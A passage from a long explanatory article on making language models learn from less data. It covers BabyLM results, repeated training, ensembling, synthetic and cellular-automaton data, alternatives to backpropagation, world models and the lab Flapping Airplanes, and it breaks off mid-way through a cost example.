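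Models do best on grammar. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the models trained on 100 million words scored about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Llama models of that size were trained on 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens, depending on the version, which is 15,000 to 115,000 times as much text. Nearly all of that extra text was unnecessary for telling good sentences from bad ones. People still do somewhat better. In BLiMP's 2020 tests, individuals chose the expected sentence about 89% of the time, while *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard in early May was 80.75%.

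The results are different for knowledge of the world. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) gives scores for the contest's official GPT-2 baseline, which has the same design as OpenAI's 2019 model but learns only from the contest's 10 million words.

| Test | Score after 10 million words | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 65.2% | 50% |
| COMPS (properties of things) | 51.8% | 50% |
| EWoK (everyday knowledge) | 50.6% | 50% |
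| Entity tracking (what is in which box) | 19.1% | 20% |

Ten times more text helps only a little with everyday knowledge. While the leaderboard was still open, the best EWoK score among 55 entries in the 100-million-word track was about 60%, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026).

A child has heard 10 million words by somewhere between 17 months and five years of age, and most children in that range can find a toy that somebody has moved to another box. But they have seen and handled boxes, which the model has only read about. The comparison is fairer for conversation. One of the award-winning papers at the 2025 workshop tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving too little information. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained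 on 10 million, but still much worse than children.

Models of this size also can't learn a task from examples in the prompt. The organizers had hoped to replace GLUE's training examples with prompts, but gave up because in-context learning wasn't reliable enough. They cite earlier research showing that the circuits behind it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 9 to 18 times what a person takes in by age 18 at Patel's rate. That gap is far smaller than the lab's ratio, but it matters because in-context learning is how large models come closest to people in learning new tasks.

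### What won and what failed

The more successful BabyLM methods usually changed the network or what it had to predict. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 contest, was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. In 2025, AMLM won on accuracy among models trained on 10 million words. It also filled in blanks, but its training focused more on words that were hard for it to predict. The winner at 100 million words was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with anything from a few words to nearly all of them missing.

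The scores below are averages over the contest's language tests, as Charpentier and colleagues report them. The GPT-BERT row gives its best version.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, retrained by the organizers | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| 2025 winner on accuracy | 58.3 (AMLM) | 58.4 (diffusion) |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million, so on this average its method was more than ten times as data-efficient. It made no more passes over its text than GPT-2, and its network was only a quarter of the size. This may be the most encouraging result in the contest, though the organizers call their GPT-2 a naive baseline, and careful tuning would probably narrow the gap. The contest made no progress at 100 million words in 2025, however, as that year's winner scored well below the 2024 winner.

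Curriculum learning, which usually means giving a model easy text before hard text, was again the most popular approach but again not among the most effective. It appeals to researchers because schools teach this way and parents speak simply to babies. Models gained more when researchers chose training text based on how the model responded to it, for example by picking the text it predicted least well.

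Adding images didn't help either. Only one team entered the 2025 track for images and text, and its model scored 26.7 on the vision tests, compared with 49.7 for the better of the organizers' two baselines. The organizers suspect this was partly due to their own rules, because they supplied the images in a processed form that is awkward to work with. In the text-only tracks, models that used more compute did not reliably score higher.

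The contest allows too few passes over the text to show what a model could learn from a small corpus with unlimited training. Other researchers have removed that limit.

### Studying the same text for longer

The simplest way to use less text is to repeat it. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can go through its text about four times with almost the same benefit as from new text, but the gains shrink quickly after that. A developer can therefore train a model almost as well with about a quarter as much text, without extra compute, since the model still processes the same number of tokens.

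With many more passes, a model starts to overfit. It memorizes the training text instead of learning patterns that also hold elsewhere, so its loss keeps falling on that text but rises on text it hasn't seen. Larger networks can memorize more. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained networks with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words. As the networks grew, grammar scores soon leveled off, and they fell for networks trained on the least text. COMPS scores kept rising over much of the size range, perhaps because remembering facts helps on that test.

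Gülbahar and colleagues improved results slightly by using the same layer 16 times in a row, which gives the network more calculation per word without more room to memorize. Trained on 10 million words, this network scored 46.2 on average, compared with 45.1 for the best ordinary network.

Kim and colleagues showed that training settings cause much of the overfitting in large networks trained on little data. Overfitting seems to be a problem for the idea that people need little data because their brains are so large, since a standard network of that size would memorize its few examples. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes over the data for each.

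They then increased weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps moving it away from zero. The best setting for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. With this tuning, larger models always did better, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what the standard method would achieve with 2.09 times as much text.

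Kim and colleagues made further gains by ensembling, which means training several networks on the same text from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. This likely helps because text often contains several clues to the same answer, and any one network learns to use only some of them. Five networks of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard method did with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation from fitted curves to infinitely many networks of infinite size. The gains were similar for corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens.

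An ensemble of eight networks takes eight times as much compute to run as a single network. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues distilled the ensemble into one network the size of a single member, by training it on the original text mixed with new text the ensemble had generated. That network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Surprisingly, a network trained on the original text plus text generated by a single network of its own size did better than its teacher.

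Kim and colleagues got their largest gain by further training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on math text. The combined predictions of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens did slightly better on math tests than one copy trained on all 73 billion tokens in the collection. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

The single copy behind that figure used poor settings, taken from the team that had published the math text. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the average score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, nearly half the way to the 39.2% that the full collection gave. The copy that read everything would presumably have improved with the same change too. The Llama model had also read trillions of tokens before the experiment began, so the gain applies to adding a skill, not to learning from nothing.

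### NanoGPT Slowrun

NanoGPT Slowrun is a public contest that takes this approach to an extreme. Entrants train a model on 100 million tokens of web text, about 77 million words, and can use as much compute as they like. The model with the lowest loss on unseen text wins.

In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026), Q Labs, the company behind the contest, announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency within a few weeks. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on the 100 million tokens, did as well as a standard model would with a billion tokens.

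By June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) had raised the gain to 12.9. Its method trains a few networks for a very long time and saves a copy of each after every two passes through the data. After each save, it makes the adjustments to the parameters large again, which pushes the network toward a different solution. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it. At the end, the method uses a small set of unseen text to set how much weight each copy gets in the final prediction. Some copies that are mediocre on their own get a lot of weight because they are right where the others are wrong.

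The improvement carries over to ordinary tests. Mandal and colleagues averaged the scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physics, and estimated that a standard model would need 16 times more text to match their result. But the scores are modest. On ARC-Easy, a set of the easier questions from school science exams, the best ensemble got 49% right, and guessing would give about 25%. A 12-year-old who has heard a similar number of words would expect a higher score, although the child has had science lessons, while the model was trained on a random sample of the web.

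The best result took 960 passes in total, so the networks processed 96 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on about 1.3 billion. If the standard model is the same size and reads its text once, this is about 74 times as much computation, not counting what was needed to learn from earlier copies. Running the result also takes a lot of computation, since the best ensemble at 256 passes combined 128 copies, though 16 did nearly as well.

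AI companies may still find such a trade attractive. According to Kim and colleagues, the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold each year. At those rates, compute would grow 74-fold in about three years, while web text would take 78 years to grow tenfold.

Other improvements need less compute. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that when text repeats, smaller batches than usual work better, and that combining documents into new sequences on every pass also helps.

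### Text from machines

A developer who has run out of text can also have a model write more. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) tested this by adding up to 32 rephrased versions of each web document to the training text. The gain in data efficiency leveled off at 1.48 times. Joining the versions into one long document, or inserting explanations into a document to lengthen it, raised the gain to 1.80 times.

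These gains count fully as data efficiency only if the model that writes the new versions hasn't itself learned from far more text.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) avoids this problem. Its method finds pairs of related documents within the corpus, trains a model to write one from the other, and uses that model to produce new text. The improvement over repeating the corpus was up to about 60% of the improvement from having 20 times more unique text.

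That makes it worth about four times more text, rather than 12, because each additional document helps less than the one before. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, 20 times more text removes about 67% of the extra loss that comes from limited data. Sixty percent of that improvement is 40%, which would take about four times more text. This conversion is rough because it assumes that performance improves in proportion to the drop in loss.

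*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that small models with little data do better with paraphrases of it, while larger models with more data do better with repetition. The gains from both methods eventually level off.

Some machine-made data contains no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change at each step according to the same rule, which depends only on each cell's neighbors. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used small random neural networks as the rules, turned the changing grids into sequences of tokens, and trained language models on 164 million of these tokens before training them on text. To predict the next grid, a model has to infer the hidden rule from the earlier ones, and the researchers hoped that learning to do this would also help with language. They found that it improved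 language modeling by up to 6% and that models learned up to 1.6 times faster.

This would fit the idea that evolution gave people a general head start, since nothing in a cellular automaton is specific to English. Stern and colleagues reproduced the result, getting a 5.4% improvement, but it mostly disappeared when they drew some of the network's random starting numbers from a much narrower range. Both kinds of model improved with this change, but the ones without the automata improved more and caught up.

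They also compared methods at equal compute. When the corpus had only 100 million tokens, training on it more times worked better than spending part of the compute on artificial data (automata, sequences resembling computer code, or strings of nested brackets). Models also lost what they had learned from the artificial data once they started training on real text.

One result held up with better starting values. Automata and brackets still helped models with 50 or 100 million tokens of text when the artificial training was added to the normal amount of language training. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. So a general head start may help at the scale of human experience, but not enough to explain much of the gap.

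### The gains on one scale

The table compares these results with a 100,000-fold gap, the lower end of the lab's range. Each gain is relative to the baseline its researchers chose.

| Method | Gain in data efficiency | What would remain of a 100,000-fold gap | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the text (Muennighoff) | About 4 | 25,000 | None, compared with the same amount of new text |
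| GPT-BERT on 10 million words (Charpentier and colleagues) | More than 10 | Less than 10,000 | No extra passes |
| Strong weight decay and five networks (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75 | 27,000 | Five large networks, many passes |
| Eight networks on math text (Kim and colleagues) | 17.5 | 5,700 | Eight networks, repeated passes |
| Slowrun's 100 million tokens (Mandal and colleagues) | 12.9 | 7,800 | About 74 times |
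| Long documents from rephrased text | 1.8 | 56,000 | A model has to write up to 32 versions of each document |
| New documents from related ones | About 4, by the conversion above | 25,000 | A model has to write the new text |
| Cellular automata (Lee and colleagues) | At most 1.6 | At least 63,000 | A short extra stage of training |

The product of the gains is about 390,000, which is inside the lab's range. If the gains multiplied when combined, researchers would already have the methods to close the gap and would only need to combine them.

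The gains from these methods can't simply be multiplied together, because the methods overlap. The Slowrun method already includes repetition, strong weight decay and an ensemble, so multiplying its factor of 12.9 by the gains from those methods would count them twice. When Mandal and colleagues added their three new ideas to an ensemble that already gave a factor of 10, the gain rose only to 12 for the same number of passes. Most of these methods also reduce overfitting, so each one helps less when another is already in use.

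The baselines also differ, and a gain over a poorly tuned baseline can vanish when someone tunes that baseline, as happened with the automata. Some gains combine, such as those from weight decay and ensembling, but the only way to find out whether two methods combine is to train a model with both.

A 100,000-fold gain may also be the wrong target for a contest like Slowrun. A model would have to predict web text as well after training on 100 million tokens as a standard model does after 10 trillion. Knowing facts, such as who played for which team, helps a lot with this, but most of those facts aren't in the smaller corpus, and no learning method could recover them. People predict text worse than models trained on far more of it, so the human brain doesn't prove that a gain of that size is possible on this measure. BabyLM's tests are closer to what the founders mean, because a person who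 has read little can pass them.

Earlier attempts to compare people and models at similar levels of ability found gaps of roughly 1,500 to 10,000 times. If those estimates are nearer the truth, a 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency would leave a gap of about 120 to 780 times. That is still large, but the gains so far are early results from small teams using ordinary networks and gradient descent. Standard pretraining evidently leaves much of a small corpus unlearned, at least when compute is plentiful. But progress has slowed. Q Labs achieved a 10-fold gain in weeks, then only a further 1.3-fold gain in about three months.

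### A gain in compute that may not be a gain in data

The Slowrun method uses more compute to learn from less data. Magic, a coding-agent startup, may have done something quite different when it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less compute. Its report gives the total compute for each of its own models but not the number of parameters or tokens, so nobody outside the company can tell how much text it saved.

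The published compute total sets some limits on how much data Magic could have saved. DeepSeek's model uses about 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Magic's matching run took 1.58 × 10^23 operations. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is operations, N is parameters used per token and D is training tokens, N × D was about 2.6 × 10^22. If Magic's model used as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's, it was trained on about 540 billion tokens, 61 times fewer than DeepSeek's. If it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, it used only about 800 million parameters per token and saved no data. Neither extreme is likely, and the truth could be almost anywhere between them. Even 540 billion tokens would be about 1,900 times what a person hears and reads by age 18.

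Part of Magic's advantage comes from choosing what to learn. The company wants a model for programming and AI research, so it gave less priority to subjects such as local news and sports. Magic's compute saving over DeepSeek's model was about 120-fold on computer science papers but only 21-fold on math papers. Skipping other subjects reduces the total text a model needs to learn computer science, but doesn't make it learn any faster from the text it reads.

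Magic's experience also suggests that the results of the small experiments in this section may not hold for large models. The company found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. It therefore tests each idea on three models, the largest with about 100 times the compute of the smallest, and keeps the idea only if the trend suggests it will still help at full scale. Kim and colleagues did something similar with corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens. The Slowrun gain comes from a corpus of 100 million tokens, while the leading models are trained on at least 100,000 times as much.

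## Changing how models learn

Most methods for learning more from a small corpus still use ordinary neural networks and gradient descent. Flapping Airplanes wants to change the learning process. The Decoder reports that this could mean new loss functions, a replacement for gradient descent and some "weird, new ideas."

The founders treat the brain as proof that data-efficient learning is possible and as the minimum a learning machine should be able to achieve, but they don't intend to copy it. In the February 2026 interview with TechCrunch, Ben Spector compared today's models to Boeing 787s and said that the lab wasn't trying to build birds. The lab's name describes what it wants to build, which is something in between.

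Brains and chips work under different constraints. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and in that time an Nvidia H100 chip can do about a trillion arithmetic operations. A synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it, while a chip has to keep fetching parameters from memory. A developer can copy a trained network exactly and run eight copies side by side, which nobody can do with a brain. A method that suits neurons may therefore be a poor choice for chips, and some methods that neurons could never use may work very well on them.

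The floor is less solid than it sounds, because even a good method might fall short of the brain on a much smaller network.

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize today's standard training method, has suggested that it may be better than the brain's. He reasoned in 2023 that language models know far more than any person but store it in about a hundredth as many connections. The founders' claim could still be true, because a method can be very good at packing knowledge into few connections and still be bad at learning from few examples.

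### Are radical ideas cheap to test?

Ben Spector told TechCrunch that radical ideas are cheaper to test than incremental ones. Many small improvements look good in a small model and disappear in a large one, so a lab has to pay for large training runs to test them. A radical idea usually fails in the first small model, and the lab can move on.

The corrected Chinchilla formula supports his point. It estimates that having only 100 million tokens of text adds about 2.5 to the loss. A method equivalent to having 1,000 times more text would reduce this to 0.2, an obvious improvement. A method equivalent to having 1% more text would lower the loss by only 0.009, and two runs of the same method with different random starting points might differ by about as much. The formula is only a rough guide for a corpus this small, but the gap between the two improvements is so large that this hardly matters.

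Testing ideas only in small models is risky because an idea that fails there may work in a large one. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which applied the network design behind language models to images. It did somewhat worse than the standard vision networks of the time when trained on 1.3 million pictures, but better when trained on 300 million. Similarly, someone who tested language models only on BabyLM's corpus would never have seen in-context learning.

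In both cases the idea needed more data, and an idea that works only with lots of data is no use to this lab. Data-efficient learning may also need a very large network, which would be a more serious problem. Even in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the largest models did best on limited text only after a big increase in weight decay. The catapulting proposal, which calls for a test with several trillion parameters, might look hopeless at every size that is inexpensive to test.

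Suppose a small test costs $10,000 and a large one costs $10 million. A billion dollars then buys 100,000 small tests or 100 large ones. Even if the small tests wrongly reject nine out of ten good ideas, a lab with enough ideas to try will find far more good ones by testing small. But this assumes that the good ideas small tests reject are much like the ones they pass. If every method that learns as data-efficiently as a person needs a huge network, small tests will reject all of them, and running more small tests won't help.

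A lab can reduce this risk by looking at how a method's score changes with model size, as well as at the score itself. For example, a new method might need four times as much data as the standard one in a network of 10 million parameters, twice as much at 100 million and the same amount at a billion. A lab that ran only the first test would reject the method, but the three results together suggest that it will need less data than the standard one in larger networks. Magic uses its three-size tests to eliminate ideas that stop working as models grow. The same procedure could identify ideas that do badly in small models but improve with size, if the lab keeps testing methods that have already failed once. Those extra tests give up part of the saving.

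Learning from a small corpus can also take a lot of computation. The best Slowrun result took about 74 times the computation of a standard run with the same loss. GV predicted that the next leap "won't come from a bigger cluster", but TBPN Digest reported that Flapping Airplanes' founders planned to spend most of their first funding round on compute.

Smith said at the launch that the lab was staying out of the bidding war for people who have trained trillion-parameter models, and was hiring a mix of experienced and new researchers. That is sensible while most of the work consists of small experiments, but it leaves the lab with less experience of scaling ideas up, the stage at which, according to Spector, promising results tend to disappear.

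### New loss functions

A new loss function is the easiest to make of the changes the founders mention, because the network and training method can stay the same. One example is harmonic loss, which David Baek, Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025.

A standard model gives every possible answer a raw score and uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Softmax depends on the absolute size of the scores. Scores of 1 and 2 become probabilities of 27% and 73%, but scores of 10 and 20 become almost exactly 0% and 100%. A model can therefore keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger, even after it has every answer right. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, says in its summary of the work that the weights keep moving toward an "infinitely distant" perfect answer and never settle.

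Harmonic loss gives each answer a location instead, and measures how far the model's internal representation of the input is from it. The probability of answer i is

p(i) = (1/dᵢⁿ) / (the sum of 1/dⱼⁿ over all answers j)

where dᵢ is the distance to answer i and n is a fixed exponent. With n = 2, distances of 1 and 2 give probabilities of 80% and 20%, and so do distances of 10 and 20. Making everything larger no longer helps. The model can only improve by moving closer to the right answer, and it can actually arrive there.

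Baek and colleagues found that models trained with harmonic loss needed less data to learn general rules in small artificial tasks, such as addition on a clock face. They also trained a version of GPT-2 with harmonic loss, but there they stressed that its internal representations were easier to interpret. So the evidence for a gain in data efficiency comes from toy problems, where, unlike in ordinary text, a single rule explains everything.

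Harmonic loss also leaves the model's goal of predicting the right answer unchanged. Changing the goal may matter more. GPT-BERT, one of the best BabyLM models, was also trained to fill in blanks. LeCun's abstract predictions and Marblestone's inherited loss functions would change the goal further. All of these proposals are compatible with gradient descent.

### How backpropagation assigns credit

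Gradient descent adjusts each parameter based on how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. For a network with a trillion parameters, testing them one at a time would take far too long. Backpropagation calculates all of these effects together by starting from the error at the output and working backward through the network.

Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The hidden neuron's activity is h = w₁ × x, and the output is y = w₂ × h. Let the input x be 1, the parameters w₁ and w₂ be 0.5 and 2, and the correct output be 2. The network calculates h = 0.5 and y = 1, so its output is too low by 1. If the loss is half the squared error, backpropagation gives these adjustments:

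- For w₂, the error times the activity that reached it: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- For w₁, the error times w₂ times the input: 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

Both parameters should increase, and w₁ should increase four times as much, because w₂ doubles w₁'s effect on the output. Gradient descent multiplies both adjustments by a small number, the learning rate, to avoid overshooting.

The adjustment to w₁ depends on w₂, the strength of a connection further along. A computer can look this up. A synapse presumably can't, because signals travel through it in one direction and there is no known way for information about the strength of later synapses to reach it. To do backpropagation exactly, the brain would need a second set of connections running backward, each kept at the same strength as its forward partner as that strength changed. It would also need to send precise positive and negative errors through them without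 disturbing the activity it is correcting. For these reasons, most neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses backpropagation in its standard form.

In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues weakened the objection about matching strengths by showing that small networks could still learn when errors were sent backward through fixed, random connections. This worked because the forward connections gradually adapted until the random signals became useful. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tried this and similar methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and all of them did much worse than backpropagation.

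Lillicrap, Hinton and others argued in 2020 that the cortex may do something close to backpropagation, by representing errors as differences in neural activity. If they are right, the brain's advantage in data efficiency probably doesn't come from how it works out which connections to change, and the lab would do better to look elsewhere for its source. Even if they are wrong, the brain may avoid backpropagation simply because neurons can't do it. Computer chips can do it, so its absence from the brain would be weak evidence that another method would be better for AI.

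### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

Predictive coding began as a theory of vision. Each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the next, and the network learns from the mismatch between prediction and activity. During training, the network receives the input and the correct output together. It first changes its activity to minimize the total mismatch, then adjusts its connections. Each adjustment depends only on the activity and mismatch at the connection's two ends.

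In the small network above, the output is held at its correct value of 2, and h is free to move. The total mismatch is

½(h − 0.5)² + ½(2 − 2h)²

which is smallest when h = 0.9. The hidden neuron is now 0.4 above what the input predicts, and the output is 0.2 above what the hidden neuron predicts. Multiplying each mismatch by the activity feeding into that connection gives adjustments of 0.4 for w₁ and 0.18 for w₂. If the network makes both in full, its output for the same input rises from 1 to 1.96, almost exactly right. Making backpropagation's adjustments in full would push the output to 6.25, although a learning rate of 0.2 would bring it to a respectable 1.89.

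One tiny network shows that the two methods can learn different things from the same example, though it can't show that predictive coding is better. Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues argued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024 that this difference helps animals. They imagine a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured, so it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Backpropagation would weaken connections that the two expectations share, so on its next visit the bear would also expect less salmon. In predictive coding, the network settles into a state that fits both the silence and the smell before it changes any connections, so the bear expects salmon almost as much as before.

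In small networks, Song and colleagues found that this way of learning did better than backpropagation when examples were few, when they came one at a time, and when the task kept changing. People outdo machines in these conditions, so this is one of the more relevant results for Flapping Airplanes, although the networks were much smaller than language models.

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, also lets activity settle before the connections change. It works in three steps:

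1. The network receives the input and settles into a stable state without any help.
2. Something nudges the output slightly toward the correct answer, and the network settles again.
3. Each connection compares the activity at its two ends in the two states, and changes in proportion to the difference divided by the strength of the nudge.

In the small network, a nudge of strength 0.01 gives adjustments of about 1.9 and 0.49. Backpropagation gave 2 and 0.5, and the results get closer as the nudge gets weaker. Scellier and Bengio proved that this holds in general for networks that settle in this way. But a rule that makes the same adjustments as backpropagation learns the same things from the same data, so it is no more data-efficient. Any advantage has to come from elsewhere, such as hardware in which the physics of the circuit does the settling and uses very little electricity. According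 to Stanciuc, using less energy is also the stated aim of Flourish, a brain-inspired AI startup led by Thomas Reardon.

Neither method has matched standard training on large problems. In 2024, Luca Pinchetti and colleagues compared predictive coding with backpropagation on image recognition. The two were about equally accurate in networks of five to seven layers, but predictive coding got worse in deeper networks, where backpropagation usually improves. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive coding networks with 128 layers by scaling the connections in a new way. Those networks performed well, but the tasks were simple, such as recognizing handwritten digits.

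In 2021, Axel Laborieux and colleagues used equilibrium propagation to train a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They reported an error rate of 11.7%, close to what backpropagation achieved with the same network. The error rate was 86%, barely better than guessing, before they improved the method by nudging the output in both directions and comparing the results.

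Almost all of these experiments gave both methods the same full set of training data and compared their final accuracy. They show that alternatives to backpropagation can nearly match its accuracy on small problems. Apart from small studies like the one by Song and colleagues, there has been little research on whether an alternative could reach the same accuracy with a thousandth of the data.

Alternatives to backpropagation are also slow on current chips. A predictive coding network may need to adjust its activations dozens of times for each example before they settle, while backpropagation needs only one forward pass and one backward pass. A developer with little data and plenty of compute could accept slower training, but only if it reduced the amount of data needed.

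### Practice in an imagined world

World models also save data by replacing real practice with simulated practice. The system trains a network to predict the result of each action, using its own experience in the real environment or recordings of others acting there. It can then try thousands of actions inside that network and use the predicted results to learn a better strategy for the real environment. Ordinary gradient descent still updates the parameters.

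This saves the most data when the rules of an environment are much simpler than the skill of acting well in it. Someone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and then improve for years without learning another rule.

EfficientZero V2, which Shengjie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, is one of the best-known examples. It converts each game screen into a compact internal code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and how promising the position is. Before each move, it simulates several possible continuations and picks the most promising. The researchers tested it on 26 Atari games, allowing it 100,000 decisions per game. Each decision lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so it had just under two hours of play per game, about as long as the professional tester who set the human scores had practiced.

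Researchers score each game by how far the program gets from random play to the human level:

normalized score = (program − random) / (human − random)

A score of 1 means the program matched the human tester. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of about 2.4 and a median of about 1.3. A few games in which it scored many times the human level raise the mean, and the tester outscored it on many others. The gap is widest in games that need long exploration. On Private Eye, a detective game, programs with two hours of practice typically score about 100 points, compared with nearly 70,000 for the tester.

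If only real play counts, the ratio of machine to human data is therefore around 1 for Atari, and below 1 for some games. The program's result is more impressive because it starts without a person's knowledge of ladders, keys and enemies. But it gets far more imagined practice than a person could fit into two hours. As with AlphaZero, needing little outside data doesn't prove that the program learns more from each experience than a person does.

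Dreamer 4 (2025), by Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, a much harder game, without playing it. To reach diamonds, a player has to gather wood, make better and better tools and dig deep underground, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 trained its world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practiced only inside that model. It was the first program to get diamonds from recordings alone, and it used about a hundredth as much data as VPT, an earlier OpenAI program that learned by imitating players.

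However, it found diamonds in fewer than 1% of its attempts, even though it made an iron pickaxe, the last tool it needed to mine them, in nearly 30%. 2,500 hours is about five months of a person's waking life, and a teenager who spent that long watching other people play Minecraft would surely find diamonds much more often.

The world model needed less data with recorded actions than those numbers suggest. Most videos don't record which buttons the player pressed, which makes them hard to learn from. Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer 4 could learn the effects of most actions from only 100 hours of recordings that included the button presses, as long as it also trained on the rest of the video without them. In principle, a robot could learn from ordinary video how objects move, and would need its own recordings only to learn what its motors do.

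Meta tried this on real robots in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a world model of the kind LeCun favors. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then control arms in laboratories it had never seen, and it picked up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts. Sixty-two hours is very little by the standards of robotics. But a million hours of video is about ten times what a person sees by age 18, so the method reduced the need for robot data, which is scarce, without reducing the total amount of data to a human level.

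Imagined practice also goes wrong when the model of the world is inaccurate. If each imagined step has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, only about 37% of 100-step sequences will have none. A system that searches for high rewards may learn to exploit the mistakes, for example by walking through a wall that isn't solid in its model. More practice inside the model can't correct this, because the missing information exists only in the real environment.

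World models offer an answer to one of Asher Spector's complaints. He said at the launch that most reinforcement learning teaches a model one task, then teaches the next in isolation, according to TBPN Digest. A robot that has learned how cups slide and tip could use this knowledge to wash dishes, set a table or pack a box, and would have less to learn each time. But a separate world model is evidently not the only way to learn new tasks quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which comes from the language-model tradition that the founders want to move beyond, already learns the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than most people.

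### What the lab has published

In January, the founders said they would work in public and soon release "research artifacts". Since then they have given interviews and spoken in April at a Sequoia event whose topics included "the frontier of data efficiency", according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). The lab's October funding announcement contains the most detailed account of its technical work, and that account is mostly about using chips more efficiently.

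The company says there that it has spent a year on software for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. This work includes the Kittens Virtual Machine, a runtime (software that manages how other programs run). The name suggests a connection to Ben Spector's research at Stanford. *ParallelKittens* (Sul, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a post Spector co-wrote, lists several earlier projects from the same group, including megakernels and ThunderKittens, which makes it easier to write fast GPU programs.

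A GPU normally runs a model as a long series of small programs, called kernels, and parts of the chip sit idle while one finishes and the next begins. A megakernel combines them into a single program so that the steps can overlap. In 2025, Spector and other Stanford researchers used a megakernel to run a small Llama model more than 1.5 times as fast as the leading software of the time could.

According to Stanciuc, Asher Spector told Bloomberg that getting even 10% more performance out of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". That is very likely true, given how much companies spend on chips, but a model that runs 10% faster still needs the same amount of training text.

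The GPU work could still help with the original goal. AI companies' software has been tuned for standard networks for years, so a new design may run slowly for reasons unrelated to its merits. A predictive coding network, which settles over many small rounds, might benefit from a megakernel. A lab that can write fast software for unusual networks can test more of them at larger sizes, which would also reduce the risk of rejecting good ideas too early. The more commercial explanation is that the lab already knows how to improve chip performance and could sell that work.

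As of early December 2026, Flapping Airplanes had not published any measured gain in data efficiency. This is only weak evidence against its ideas, since the lab is about a year old and Cahn expects such research to take five to ten years. The founders may also be keeping good results private, because they plan to sell the technology eventually.

Flapping Airplanes could produce a convincing result without spending much or revealing how its method works. BabyLM and Slowrun both fix the amount of training text and publish strong scores to beat. If Ben Spector is right that a radical idea can be tested cheaply in a small model, a thousandfold gain in data efficiency, or even a fiftyfold one, should be visible on 100 million tokens.

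## Effects on cost and capability

A thousandfold gain on a small corpus would be a scientific success, but it would matter commercially only if a shortage of data holds AI back. In the February 2026 interview with TechCrunch, Asher Spector gave several reasons to think it does. He said that companies could deploy data-efficient models far more easily, and that AI might become usable in fields with little data. He also suggested that models trained on less data might understand it more deeply. He called these last two ideas hypotheses and said he didn't know the answer.

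### The cost of teaching a model a new task

Spector said a million-fold gain in data efficiency would probably make a model "a million times easier to put into the economy". This would be literally true only if data were almost the entire cost of using a model.

A large insurer might want a model to assess 100,000 water-damage claims a year. AI companies rarely say what they pay for an example from an expert, so everything below except the price of the model is an assumption.

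- An expert who charges $100 an hour takes half an hour to write each training example, so an example costs $50.
- Connecting the model to the insurer's records and payment system costs $500,000.
- An employee who costs $50 an hour spends six minutes checking each assessment, or $5 a claim.
- The model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 10,000 for each claim. Claude Fable 5.2, the AI company Anthropic's strongest public model, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That comes to 80 cents a claim.

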